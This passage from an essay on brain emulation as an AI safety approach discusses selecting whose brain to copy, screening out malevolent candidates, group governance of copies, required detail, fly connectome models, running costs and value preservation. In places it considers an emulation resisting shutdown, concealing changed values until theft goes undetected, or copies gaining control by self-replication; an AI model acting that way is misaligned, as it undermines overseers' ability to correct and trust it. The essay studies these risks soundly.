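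Willingness to do this is only weak evidence of callousness, since a compassionate person might accept it for a great enough benefit, as some medical researchers accept experiments on animals. The effect also depends on whether emulations can experiment on themselves without permission. A single organisation or regulator that controlled the technology could forbid the experiments or run them slowly.

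One selection effect might make the first volunteers unusually careful, since many people who are keen on emulation today also worry about AI safety. But this effect is probably smaller than the harmful ones. Even if most people who worry about AI safety like the idea of emulation, they may be a minority of those who do.

In a survey study, *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) found that people were more likely to approve of mind uploading if they scored high on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would matter instead. According to Neuroscience News' *Machiavellianism Predicts Approval of Mind Upload Technology*, psychopathy was linked to approval only through Machiavellianism. The researchers concluded that antisocial people might take up the technology disproportionately.

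That goes further than the evidence, because approving of a technology is different from volunteering for it. A Machiavellian might approve but prefer that other people try it first. Fear of death also predicts approval, as Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues note in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, while religious belief may have the opposite effect. If fear of death also led people to volunteer, it would be an awkward trait to copy, since the emulation might resist being switched off.

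### What power does to people

People with power often behave badly. There are three common explanations, and each calls for a different precaution. If power changes people, careful selection will not help much, and the makers should limit what the emulation can do. If power reveals what people were already like, the makers could give candidates some power and watch what they do with it. If power attracts the worst people, the makers should be wary of anyone who applies.

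Historians cannot easily separate these explanations, because kings and company directors were not chosen at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues avoided this problem in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* by randomly appointing leaders among students from a Swiss business school, who played for real money. In their first experiment, 162 leaders each decided how to divide points with anonymous followers in the same room.

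By default a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more at a cost to the follower of 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, with the same total loss spread among them. Some also had a fourth option, which gained the leader 150 points and cost the followers 180. The researchers then estimated how likely leaders were to choose an option that hurt their followers:

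| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked students what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the option that hurt followers. The researchers announced this result and then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each. Partway through, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and later they could also choose the more harmful fourth option.

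Among leaders who had not endorsed hurting followers in the poll, 47 per cent of those with little power never did it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

The researchers appointed the leaders at random, so the difference cannot be due to bad people seeking power. It is less clear that power changed anybody's values. A leader with the fourth option could gain three times as much by being selfish. A leader with three followers also did less harm to each of them, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might always have been unwilling to take 60 points from one person but willing to take 20 from each of three. Leaders whose power stayed low behaved no worse in the last five rounds than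 in the first five, so there was no sign of gradual moral decline when the options stayed the same.

On either reading, the bookkeeper's behaviour in a job with little power gives the trustees of the housing charity a poor guide to what her copy would do with a lot of power. More than half of the leaders with little power also broke the rule they endorsed, which suggests that many people need very little temptation to break such a rule when nobody can punish them.

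The leaders in these experiments were business students of about 21, the average payment in the second experiment was about $59, and nobody could get caught. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a conscientious fifty-year-old with a reputation to lose would behave. But an emulation that controlled important machines might also have little to fear from being caught, and the sums involved would be much larger.

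Other experiments suggest that the effect of power depends on the person. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who cared little about being moral became more self-interested when they had power. In their own experiment, power affected leaders with low testosterone, but it affected those with high testosterone more. Mead (2018), studying power and narcissism, starts from the observation that not everyone misuses power. These results support careful selection, but the failure of the honesty questionnaire shows that selection should not rely on people's own descriptions of their honesty.

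Many of the better-known experiments on power are weaker than this one. Often the volunteers only remembered or imagined having power, and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Some famous results have also failed when other researchers checked them. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, apparently because of their role. Thibault Le Texier, in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), used the archives to show that the experimenters had coached the guards. When Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another mock prison with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

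Some research on posture also failed to replicate. Dana Carney and colleagues reported in 2010 that standing in a powerful pose raised people's testosterone and appetite for risk. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with about five times as many people and found neither effect, although the volunteers said they felt more powerful. Failures like these are a reason not to treat "power corrupts" as a law of psychology, though they do not count directly against the Swiss experiments, which used real money and random appointment.

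The third explanation, that power attracts the worst people, has historical support. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) discuss people who score very high on at least some of four "dark" traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were such people. People like this may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, partly because some of these traits involve a craving for power or fame. Ruthlessness can also help someone get it, since a person who hesitates to betray a friend is at a disadvantage in a violent struggle for control of a state.

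Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, and that ideology and political instability also matter, possibly more than personality. But they point out that Gorbachev ruled much the same system as Stalin, with broadly the same official beliefs, and did far less harm. Circumstances may explain part of the difference, since the Soviet Union was much more settled in 1985 than in the 1930s. Still, it's hard to believe that Stalin's character had no effect.

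### Screening out dangerous people

Althaus and Baumann think it is crucial to screen people for malevolence before copying them, especially the first few, who might greatly influence what followed. How well the screening worked would depend on the applicants as well as the test.

Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of people with a dangerous trait and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of everyone else. These figures are invented, and no existing test is known to do so well. The table shows the results for 100,000 applicants if 1 per cent had the trait, and if 10 per cent did.

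| | 1% have the trait | 10% have the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous applicants | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous applicants who pass | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other applicants who pass | 89,100 | 81,000 |
| Dangerous share of those who pass | about 0.1% | about 1.2% |

Passing the test divides the odds that a candidate is dangerous by nine, whatever the odds were beforehand. Attracting ten times as many dangerous applicants therefore slightly more than cancels the benefit of testing. If emulation appeals especially to people who want power, a project that advertises for volunteers could end up with a worse list of candidates after testing than if it had picked people at random without testing them.

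A project could reduce this problem by approaching people who had not applied. Althaus and Baumann note that political officeholders chosen by lottery are as likely to be malevolent as the general population, which may be an improvement on choosing them through fierce competition for power. A project could draw names at random, or ask people who had given up power when they could have kept it. Candidates would still have to consent, so some self-selection would remain, but nobody could get onto the list by seeking a place on it.

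The other weakness is that the most dangerous candidates would be the hardest to catch. A common test for psychopathy has one group of questions about cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another about impulsiveness and uncontrolled anger. Althaus and Baumann think that people who score high on the first group but low on the second are probably the most dangerous, because they have the self-control to stay out of prison and the intelligence to give the right answers. Feygin and colleagues would exclude people with convictions or diagnoses, which would mostly catch the impulsive ones. If 10 per cent of applicants were dangerous, and the invented test caught only 30 per cent of them because the rest knew how to answer it, about 8 per cent of those who passed would be dangerous.

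People are not reliable judges of this in person either. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. A candidate would find it harder to deceive assessors who interviewed former colleagues, partners and neighbours than to cheat on a questionnaire. Governments already conduct such interviews for top-secret security clearances. But a skilled manipulator might have charmed the interviewees as well.

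Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at someone else's pain. But researchers would have to develop the method on people they already knew to be malevolent, and those would mostly be people who had been caught. An emulation project could also test the finished copy in situations that nobody could arrange for the original. If the copy behaved badly, though, the project would not know whether the fault lay in the copying or in the choice of person to copy.

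A 1.2 per cent chance that the charity's bookkeeper is dangerous might be acceptable, since employers take such risks whenever they hire. Even a 0.1 per cent chance would be too high for a machine that could not be stopped, if the alternative was to keep the machine under control.

### One template or many

If an employer hires 1,000 people from a pool in which 1.2 per cent are dangerous, it will probably get about a dozen dangerous employees, and the others may notice them. If it runs 1,000 copies of one person from the same pool, there is a 1.2 per cent chance that all of them are dangerous; otherwise none are. The copies would also share any ordinary blind spot, so a copy of a bookkeeper checking another copy's accounts would tend to miss the same mistakes and accept the same excuses.

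Copying several people makes it more likely that at least one is dangerous and less likely that most of them are. With three people from that pool, the chance that at least one has the trait is about 3.6 per cent, and the chance that two or more have it is about 0.04 per cent. A group is therefore safer than one person if important actions need a majority, but more dangerous if any member can do serious harm alone.

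Majority voting works much less well against temptations that most people feel. In the Swiss experiment, leaders with the most power had a 78 per cent chance of choosing to hurt their followers. If three people each had that chance and voted independently, a majority would choose it about 88 per cent of the time. Requiring all three to agree would lower this to about 47 per cent, but it would also let one stubborn or malicious member block a necessary action. These calculations assume that members do not influence each other, but they would. A single objection might shame the others into behaving well, or two members might wear down the third.

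Milgram's experiments give some reason to hope that disagreement helps, since far fewer people went up to the maximum shock after seeing two apparent fellow volunteers refuse than when acting alone. That is an argument for choosing members who are likely to object to different things, such as a nurse, a judge and a trade union official. Feygin and colleagues prefer a team of AI safety researchers, who would know more about the dangers, but people from one small profession often share the same assumptions and may know one another well.

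Eth thinks that a well-coordinated group of emulations from diverse cultures would begin to embody the shared, better-informed wishes that Yudkowsky wanted AI to follow. A dozen people could not represent eight billion, and they might not agree. But they could at least point out when a plan mistook one culture's preferences for everyone's, which emulations of a single person would be much less likely to notice.

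Participants at a workshop held by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, discussed a similar choice about who should control AI. Wiley (2019) reports in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a small group of wise people would be safer than collective control. Goertzel favoured collective control because the people in charge now are company and military leaders whom nobody chose for their wisdom. Wiley was doubtful, since crowds can turn into mobs and majorities can oppress minorities. This objection applies less to a small, carefully chosen group, but its members could still outvote one who spoke for an unpopular minority. Giving each member a veto over certain kinds of harm would help.

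Any such arrangement would fail if members could copy themselves freely, because a member who made 1,000 copies could win every vote or gain control by doing more of the work. The makers would have to give each template, rather than each copy, one vote and an equal share of computing power, and prevent the group from changing those rules. They would also have to scan and check several brains instead of one, which would probably not be worth the extra expense for a bookkeeping job under human supervision. But if the emulations had real power over people, a varied group under these rules would be a much better choice than even an excellent individual, because no available test could show that the individual would stay excellent.

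## Setting the level of detail for useful work

Once the housing charity's trustees had chosen whose brain to copy, someone would have to decide how much detail to copy. The obvious aim is a copy that can do the bookkeeper's job. Making one is easier than making a copy that keeps her values, but nobody knows how much detail even a competent copy would need.

### From a parts list to a working copy

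Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a scale of success for emulation projects after a workshop in Oxford the previous year:

| Stage | What the makers would have |
|---|---|
| Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some scale, with their properties and interactions |
| Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional image of a whole brain |
| Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with an entry for every object in the brain |
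| Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but nobody in particular |
| Individual emulation | A model more like one particular brain than any other, with most of that person's memories and skills |
| Role-fit emulation | A model that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in a human job |
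| Mind emulation | A model with conscious experiences like the original's |
| Personal identity emulation | A model that is a continuation of the original person |

An employer wants a role-fit emulation. This is nearly the same as an economically functional emulation, except that Sandberg and Bostrom did not ask whether it would be worth the cost of running.

Role-fit emulation comes after individual emulation in the table, but a project might achieve it without achieving individual emulation first. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unclear how filling a role, having a mind and being the same person relate to each other or to the earlier stages. A species-generic emulation could perhaps learn bookkeeping as a school-leaver does and do the job without being a copy of any particular person.

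A copy of the actual bookkeeper could also do the job with altered values. It could reconcile accounts, chase late rent and answer the director's emails whether it cared about the tenants, its own reputation or nothing beyond finishing the task. The charity would notice rudeness or missing money, but not a change that affected the copy's behaviour only when it could steal without being caught.

None of the nine descriptions mentions values. Even an individual emulation only has to resemble the original person's brain more than it resembles anyone else's, which allows large differences because other people's brains differ greatly from hers. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a limiting case of role-fit, in which people who know the original cannot tell whether she or the emulation is answering them. This is much stricter than requiring the emulation to do her job, but it would still miss any part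 of her character that those people had never seen.

### How fine the model must be

Sandberg and Bostrom also listed eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala presented at the workshop. Most of the finer levels include everything in the level above and add something.

| Level of detail | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing in the abstract, as in early AI programs |
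| 2. Brain regions | Whole regions and the links between them |
| 3. Populations | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking networks | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its connections |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in different parts of each cell |
| 6. Metabolites | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
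| 7. Proteins | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8 and 9. Protein complexes | How proteins fit together, and where they are in the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Modellers need to understand a lot about the brain to emulate it coarsely, because they have to specify what a whole region does. Finer emulation requires less understanding but far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation at the quantum level might be fundamentally infeasible.

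Emulating a brain at an intermediate level of detail requires assuming what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that events above a certain size do not depend on the details of what happens below it. Someone can emulate an old computer without simulating its electrons, because the program gives the same answer whatever each electron does. Turbulent water lacks this separation, since small eddies can alter large ones. The brain could be like either. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it had sensed, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. They concede that brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable scale exists.

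Participants at the workshop had no emulation to test their views on, so their estimates of the detail needed were informed guesses. In an informal poll, most seemed to favour something between spiking networks and metabolites. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need some detail about protein complexes. Fiala considered spiking networks the minimum for capturing what is specific to one person's brain, but expected that a complete account of how neurons compute would need metabolites or finer detail.

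Randal Koene, who attended the workshop, later objected that this was not a proper plan. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he pointed out that the workshop's white paper was almost entirely about scanning the brain's structure and did not deal with system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Koene thought this problem forces researchers to specify what would count as a satisfactory emulation. He has a point, because a modeller who has not decided what the copy is for cannot know when to stop adding detail.

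Zanichelli and colleagues name the choice of which biological details to model as one of the field's central unresolved problems. They want researchers to record the activity, wiring and molecules of the same individual worm, fish or fly, and then test which details a faithful model needs. They also think that passively recording a brain is often not enough to determine a model's settings, and that researchers will have to switch neurons on and off and observe the effects.

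To estimate computing needs, they compare two kinds of model. In one, each neuron is a single point that fires when its input reaches a threshold, as in a spiking network. In the other, each neuron has five compartments, which is closer to the electrophysiology level. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would then need around 0.1 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and one to two terabytes of memory. One recent AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need several chips.

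At the same computing power and memory per neuron, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would need 26 to 340 petaflops and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (1,300 to 2,600 terabytes) of memory.

A connectome alone is coarser than any model the workshop favoured, because it leaves out how neurons fire. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum gives a more radical reason to think it would not be enough. A former student of his reconstructs the argument in a comment under the blog post *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. According to this reconstruction, there is good evidence that people experience more than they can report. For example, people who see twelve letters for a fraction of a second usually say they saw them all but can name only about four. If people do experience more than they can report, their experience must depend on something besides the connectome. Being drawn to some things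 and repelled by others requires the right kind of experience, so an emulation of the connectome alone would have no motivation.

If this is right, such a copy would be useless as an employee. It might know how to reconcile the accounts but have no inclination to do it. But the argument is not very convincing as reconstructed. Experience that people cannot report might still depend on wiring, for instance in visual areas with weak links to speech. The reconstruction also defines motivation as a disposition to approach or avoid things, and a copy could have the same dispositions without feeling anything.

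A less philosophical argument leads to much the same practical conclusion. Motivation depends heavily on dopamine and other chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and a wiring diagram does not show the levels of these chemicals from moment to moment. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most brain models still omit them.

### What worm and fly models reproduce

Nobody has faithfully emulated even the 302-neuron nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, although biologists have had a wiring diagram of it since 1986. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced models of the animal, links a simulated nervous system to a simulated body and reproduces basic movement. But its connection strengths are fixed, so it cannot learn, and it does not represent any individual worm.

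Fruit flies have hundreds of times as many neurons, and a crude model of their brains has worked surprisingly well. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how simple the model is. Every neuron has the same firing threshold, delay and speed of response. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses, or points of contact, between the two neurons, multiplied by one number for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error. They also relied on software predictions of which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them.

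Even so, when the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity reached the motor neurons that real flies use for feeding. The model also reproduced part of the circuit for cleaning the antennae. This is good evidence that wiring alone determines a fair amount of simple behaviour in flies. Research on vision provides more evidence. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, a simulation of the optic lobe, the part of the fly's brain that processes vision, accurately predicts which neurons in living flies respond to different images.

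Eon Systems, where Shiu is now head of engineering, has claimed in an announcement that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", and Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* reprints the claim. Shiu and colleagues tested the model on particular circuits, mostly by asking whether activating certain neurons would set off a response that also occurs in real flies, so the figure is not a share of everything a fly does. A score on such tests also depends on how often activating neurons has no effect. If 90 out of 100 neurons had no effect on feeding, a model that always predicted "no effect" would be 90 per cent accurate.

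In March 2026 Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself and then eating. The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and makes it possible to separate what researchers measured from what they assumed or trained:

| Part of the fly | Where it came from |
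|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measurement, from electron microscope images of a real fly |
| Whether a connection excites or inhibits | Prediction by software |
| How each neuron fires | Assumption that one simple equation fits them all |
| Shape of the body | Measurement, from an X-ray scan of a real fly |
| How strongly brain signals affect the body | Choice by Eon's engineers |
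| Leg movements in walking | Training to imitate real flies |
| Vision | A separate model, with little effect on what the fly does |
| Hunger, hormones and learning | Mostly missing |

A real fly's brain controls its body through more than a thousand neurons that run down from the head. Eon used a handful of them as controls, like a steering wheel and an accelerator, and left the details of movement to trained software. The simulated brain influences when the fly turns or cleans itself, but it does not compute the leg movements.

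Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with what she called a "digital sphinx". *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that her team attached a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that a random network connected to Eon's simulated body in the same way might also walk. He said Eon had not published enough to show whether its model was any better. Shiu accepted that Eon's model was not "a full blown copy of a fly".

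Brunton's experiment shows that realistic walking provides almost no evidence of a realistic brain. It casts less doubt on the results for feeding and antenna cleaning, because Shiu and colleagues had obtained those from the wiring before anyone attached a body. Eon could settle much of the argument by scrambling the fly's connections and checking which behaviours remain.

A more complete map, a new connectome of a male fly, became popular in September 2026. It has more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain towards the muscles. The journal *Cell* published the scientific paper on 3 September, and within days programmers had simulated flies playing video games.

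The software engineer Alex Wormuth connected his fly to the shooting game *Doom*. His program turns the brightness and colour of each frame into signals to about 4,100 visual neurons and translates the resulting activity into turning, moving and shooting. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, in the hope that the fly will learn to avoid damage. Infobae reported that the character still had not survived after thousands of rounds. Wormuth says in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that the fly has killed an enemy but probably hasn't learned that the game requires this.

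Mineault looked at how several other, seemingly more skilful simulated flies work and found that the connectome often contributes very little. The maker of a fly that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it had trained on a single piece of music, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Some programmers had put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and others had adjusted the strengths of its connections until it did what they wanted. Mineault says that no one has uploaded a fly, and he thinks getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into action is an unsolved research problem.

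On the 2008 scale, the fly models reach functional emulation at best, since they lack a fly's full range of behaviour and its ability to learn. Flies are also an easier case than people. Mineault explains that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A bookkeeper, for example, had to learn double-entry accounting, so much of her skill must consist of connection strengths that no fly model has had to reproduce.

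### Why a working copy has to learn

A frozen emulation, whose connections stay as they were at the scan, could hear a question and answer it, but it could not remember the conversation for long. Brains remember the last few seconds partly through continuing activity and partly through brief changes in how readily a synapse transmits. A frozen emulation could include both. Remembering the last hour requires longer-lasting changes in the strength of connections. Over days and weeks, neurons also form new connections and lose old ones.

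Henry Molaison is the nearest human case to a frozen emulation. In 1953 surgeons treating his epilepsy removed most of his hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of facts and events. He could hold an intelligent conversation and do crosswords, but he forgot people within minutes of meeting them. He could still improve at some physical skills with practice, which a frozen emulation could not do.

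If a tenant told the copied bookkeeper that she had changed banks, the copy would have forgotten within an hour. It could leave itself notes, much as language models rely on the text of the task so far because their connection strengths normally stay fixed while they work. But developers train these models to use very long texts, while a human brain has to read its notes through its eyes. Rereading them would take up more and more of the copy's day, and it would never get quicker at the job.

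A frozen emulation might still do tasks that take a minute or so, such as deciding whether an invoice looks suspicious. Its makers could reset it after each task. Most human jobs last much longer than a minute, so a role-fit emulation would almost certainly need working learning rules.

The rules for how synapses change are harder to discover than the rules for firing. To see how a synapse changes over an afternoon, researchers would have to observe it repeatedly and in fine detail inside an intact brain, but the microscopes that can map every synapse work only on dead tissue. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to measure but may behave differently. Most brain models therefore leave out long-term learning, and the rest use rules tested mainly under artificial conditions. Slightly wrong rules might be good enough for bookkeeping but still alter the emulated person's character over months.

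### What it would cost to run

The most detailed recent estimate of running costs comes from a memo posted on an internet forum in 2026. The writer did many of the calculations with an AI model and describes them as rough. By this estimate, an emulation that ran at human speed and could learn would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or an equivalent number of newer ones. At $2 an hour per chip, running it on 20,000 H100s would cost $40,000 an hour.

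The writer started from data that Zanichelli and colleagues had released with their report, including the computation needed for each neuron and synapse. Without any shortcuts, the total is about 14,000 petaflops, roughly 40 times the highest figure that comes from scaling up their estimate for a mouse neuron. Updating 170 trillion synapses accounts for 98 per cent of the 14,000 petaflops and almost all of the difference. Most synapses are idle at any given moment, so the writer then recalculated the total with each synapse updated only when a signal arrives. This reduced it to between 300 and 1,000 petaflops, close to the top of the range from the mouse figures.

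The disagreement matters less than it seems to because, after these savings, memory determines the number of chips, and the two sources agree well on memory. Scaling up the mouse figures gives 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fill 16,000 to 32,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Those figures leave out long-term learning, which roughly doubles the memory needed. Storing numbers less precisely offsets only part of the increase.

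The estimate of $40,000 an hour also depends on the assumption that the emulation can do without many of its weakest connections. Nobody has tested this on a realistic brain model. If every connection has to stay, the cost is about $80,000 an hour.

Even at the lower figure, an emulation would be too expensive for almost any ordinary job. If the charity pays its bookkeeper $30 an hour, her copy would cost about 1,300 times as much. The writer thinks the same chips might run an emulation at up to five times human speed, which would lower the cost to $8,000 per hour of work, or about 270 times her wage. If the price of computing halved every two years, a copy running at human speed would cost the same as the bookkeeper after about 20 years. But other AI would also get cheaper in that time, and the 20,000 chips could already run more than a thousand copies of a leading language model.

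A tenfold error would not change this conclusion. On present hardware, an emulation could be role-fit without being economically functional, because it could do the job but cost more to run than the work was worth. The exceptions would be jobs for which someone would pay a very large sum to have one particular person, or at least a human mind. Otherwise, the makers would have to wait for cheaper computing or simplify the model, and they would be under pressure to simplify it for as long as they had to cover their costs.

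The limit on speed also weakens Salamon's early argument for emulation. At five times human speed, the researchers in her scenario would have 20 years to work on safety instead of 4,000. Speed is limited because the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and the chips have to exchange results after each step. At a hundred times human speed, they would have a millionth of a second per step, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and return. Purpose-built hardware might do better, but simulations so far have been much slower. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, and each second of brain activity took about two minutes to simulate.

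### How long it might take

Someone would have to scan a brain before any of these costs arose. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons by hand would then cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software has since reduced the cost of correction to about that of imaging, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but it does not speed up the imaging. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped this way is one cubic millimetre, and current projects are attempting 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of the brain.

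The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon would need much faster scanning, and then a far better model than its fly model.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. At the Wellcome Trust's rate, scanning a human brain would take 10,000 electron microscopes about 24 years. A newer method swells the tissue so that synapses are visible under cheaper light microscopes. The forum writer estimates that 16,000 light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. That would require combining the fastest existing microscopes with the most detailed way of preparing tissue, which nobody has yet done.

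Advanced AI might speed up the software and the modelling, but some of the work would still take a fixed time. Neurons for experiments on learning take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks. The forum writer thinks the process would take at least six months even if everything worked first time, and more probably over a year. A careful project would also scan and emulate several mice, and perhaps monkeys, before a human brain. Scanning destroys the tissue, so if the makers later found that they had recorded too little, they could not scan the same person again.

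## Setting the level of detail that would preserve a person's values

The makers would have only one chance to scan the bookkeeper's brain, so they would have to decide beforehand how much detail her values depend on. Current surveys of the field give them little help. Zanichelli and colleagues chose not to discuss whether an emulation would preserve someone's personality, and they offer "only a glimpse" of brain chemistry and of how connections change. Nobody has a human emulation to experiment on, but researchers have studied how conduct changed in many people whose brains were altered by injury, drugs or dementia.

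### What has to match

Choices matter most because they affect other people. The copy should do what the bookkeeper would do, including on the rare days when she could hide a loss and get away with it. But it need not match her on every occasion. She is short with tenants on some mornings and patient on others, depending on how she slept. A copy that was short with them about as often would have kept that part of her character, even if it happened on different mornings.

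Nobody can list every situation in advance, so the makers also need to know whether the copy has the emotional responses behind her choices. If she refuses to hide a loss because she would be ashamed, a copy without shame might still refuse because it remembers that hiding losses is against the rules, but nothing would stop it in a situation the rules did not mention. An internal state that made some options very hard to choose, as shame does, would be enough, whether or not the copy felt anything.

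The copy should also change its mind the way she does. She might listen to her sister but not to the director, and accept an unwelcome argument only after a week of arguing with it. This is hard to check, because the original would no longer be there for comparison. There may also be no single right answer, since her views after ten years could depend on what she read and whom she met. A fair test would compare the range of views the copy might reach with the range she might have reached after the same experiences.

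### How much difference to allow

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, considers how to tell a powerful AI to scan a person's brain and run an accurate enough model of it. He calls a simulation adequate if using it instead of the real brain loses at most a small amount of value, epsilon. He does not require an exact match, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until two copies behave differently.

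This definition would work only if the AI knew which differences people care about. A slight error in how it modelled serotonin, a chemical that affects mood among other things, might turn the person into a psychopath, while many other errors did no harm. Yudkowsky hoped that a simpler standard, faithfulness, would rule out the dangerous errors along with many harmless ones. The AI would check single neurons and synapses, then groups of up to about two cortical columns, which are small cylinders of cortex containing thousands of neurons. If all the pieces behaved correctly, the whole brain should too. Testing pieces would also avoid running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each and then deleting them, which might amount to killing millions of people.

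Keeping the error in each piece within the brain's own noise may not be enough, because the errors could all point in the same direction. Yudkowsky raises this doubt after considering an error no bigger than the effect of one extra phonon, the smallest unit of vibration. Such an error might seem too small to matter, since heat constantly jostles the molecules in a neuron.

To take invented figures, suppose that the strength of the signal at each synapse varies randomly by about 10 per cent, and that the model's error at each synapse is only 1 per cent. The model would easily pass a test of single synapses. But independent random variations partly cancel out, and their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of their number. Across a million synapses, they shift the average by only about 0.01 per cent. If the model's errors all point the same way, they shift it by the full 1 per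 cent, a hundred times as much. Such errors are likely because modellers use the same equation for many cells. If that equation slightly overestimates serotonin release, it will do so in all of them.

The makers could tighten the test by also checking averages over groups of synapses, such as all those that release serotonin. But they could group synapses in endless ways, and some would be pointless. Yudkowsky remarks that one could see the brain as computing whether the total number of synapse activations is odd or even, and nobody wants to preserve that. So the makers would need some idea of which groups matter to a person's values, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

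In a comment on the article, Christiano proposed judging the whole model by its behaviour. An examiner as capable as the modeller should find it hard to tell the model from the real system by comparing their inputs and outputs. This avoids the problem of choosing groups, but it depends on the examiner noticing a difference that might appear only in a rare situation. Christiano thought a powerful examiner would probably find this easy if the difference was really important, and guessed that Yudkowsky would think it far too hard to count on.

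Neither of them specifies how large epsilon should be. The right size would have to depend on what the copy was for and how long it would run before anyone reset it.

### When brain damage changes conduct

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in 1985. Their patient, EVR, was the accountant for a house-building firm. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as happily married with two children and a leader in his community. Surgeons then removed a tumour, and he lost tissue from the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes.

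Afterwards his intelligence and memory were still above average, and he did very well on many psychological tests. But *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that he drifted through several jobs, went bankrupt in a risky venture with a partner of doubtful reputation, and divorced twice in two years. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

*Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* points out that EVR had followed social rules for most of his life before he stopped acting on them, so he had not simply failed to learn them. A copy with the same fault could recite the charity's code of conduct and ignore it. One patient cannot show how often this happens. Doctors have also seen similar changes after damage to several other parts of the brain, including the hypothalamus and the front of the temporal lobes. If several parts of the brain support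 decent conduct, the makers could not protect it by modelling one region especially well.

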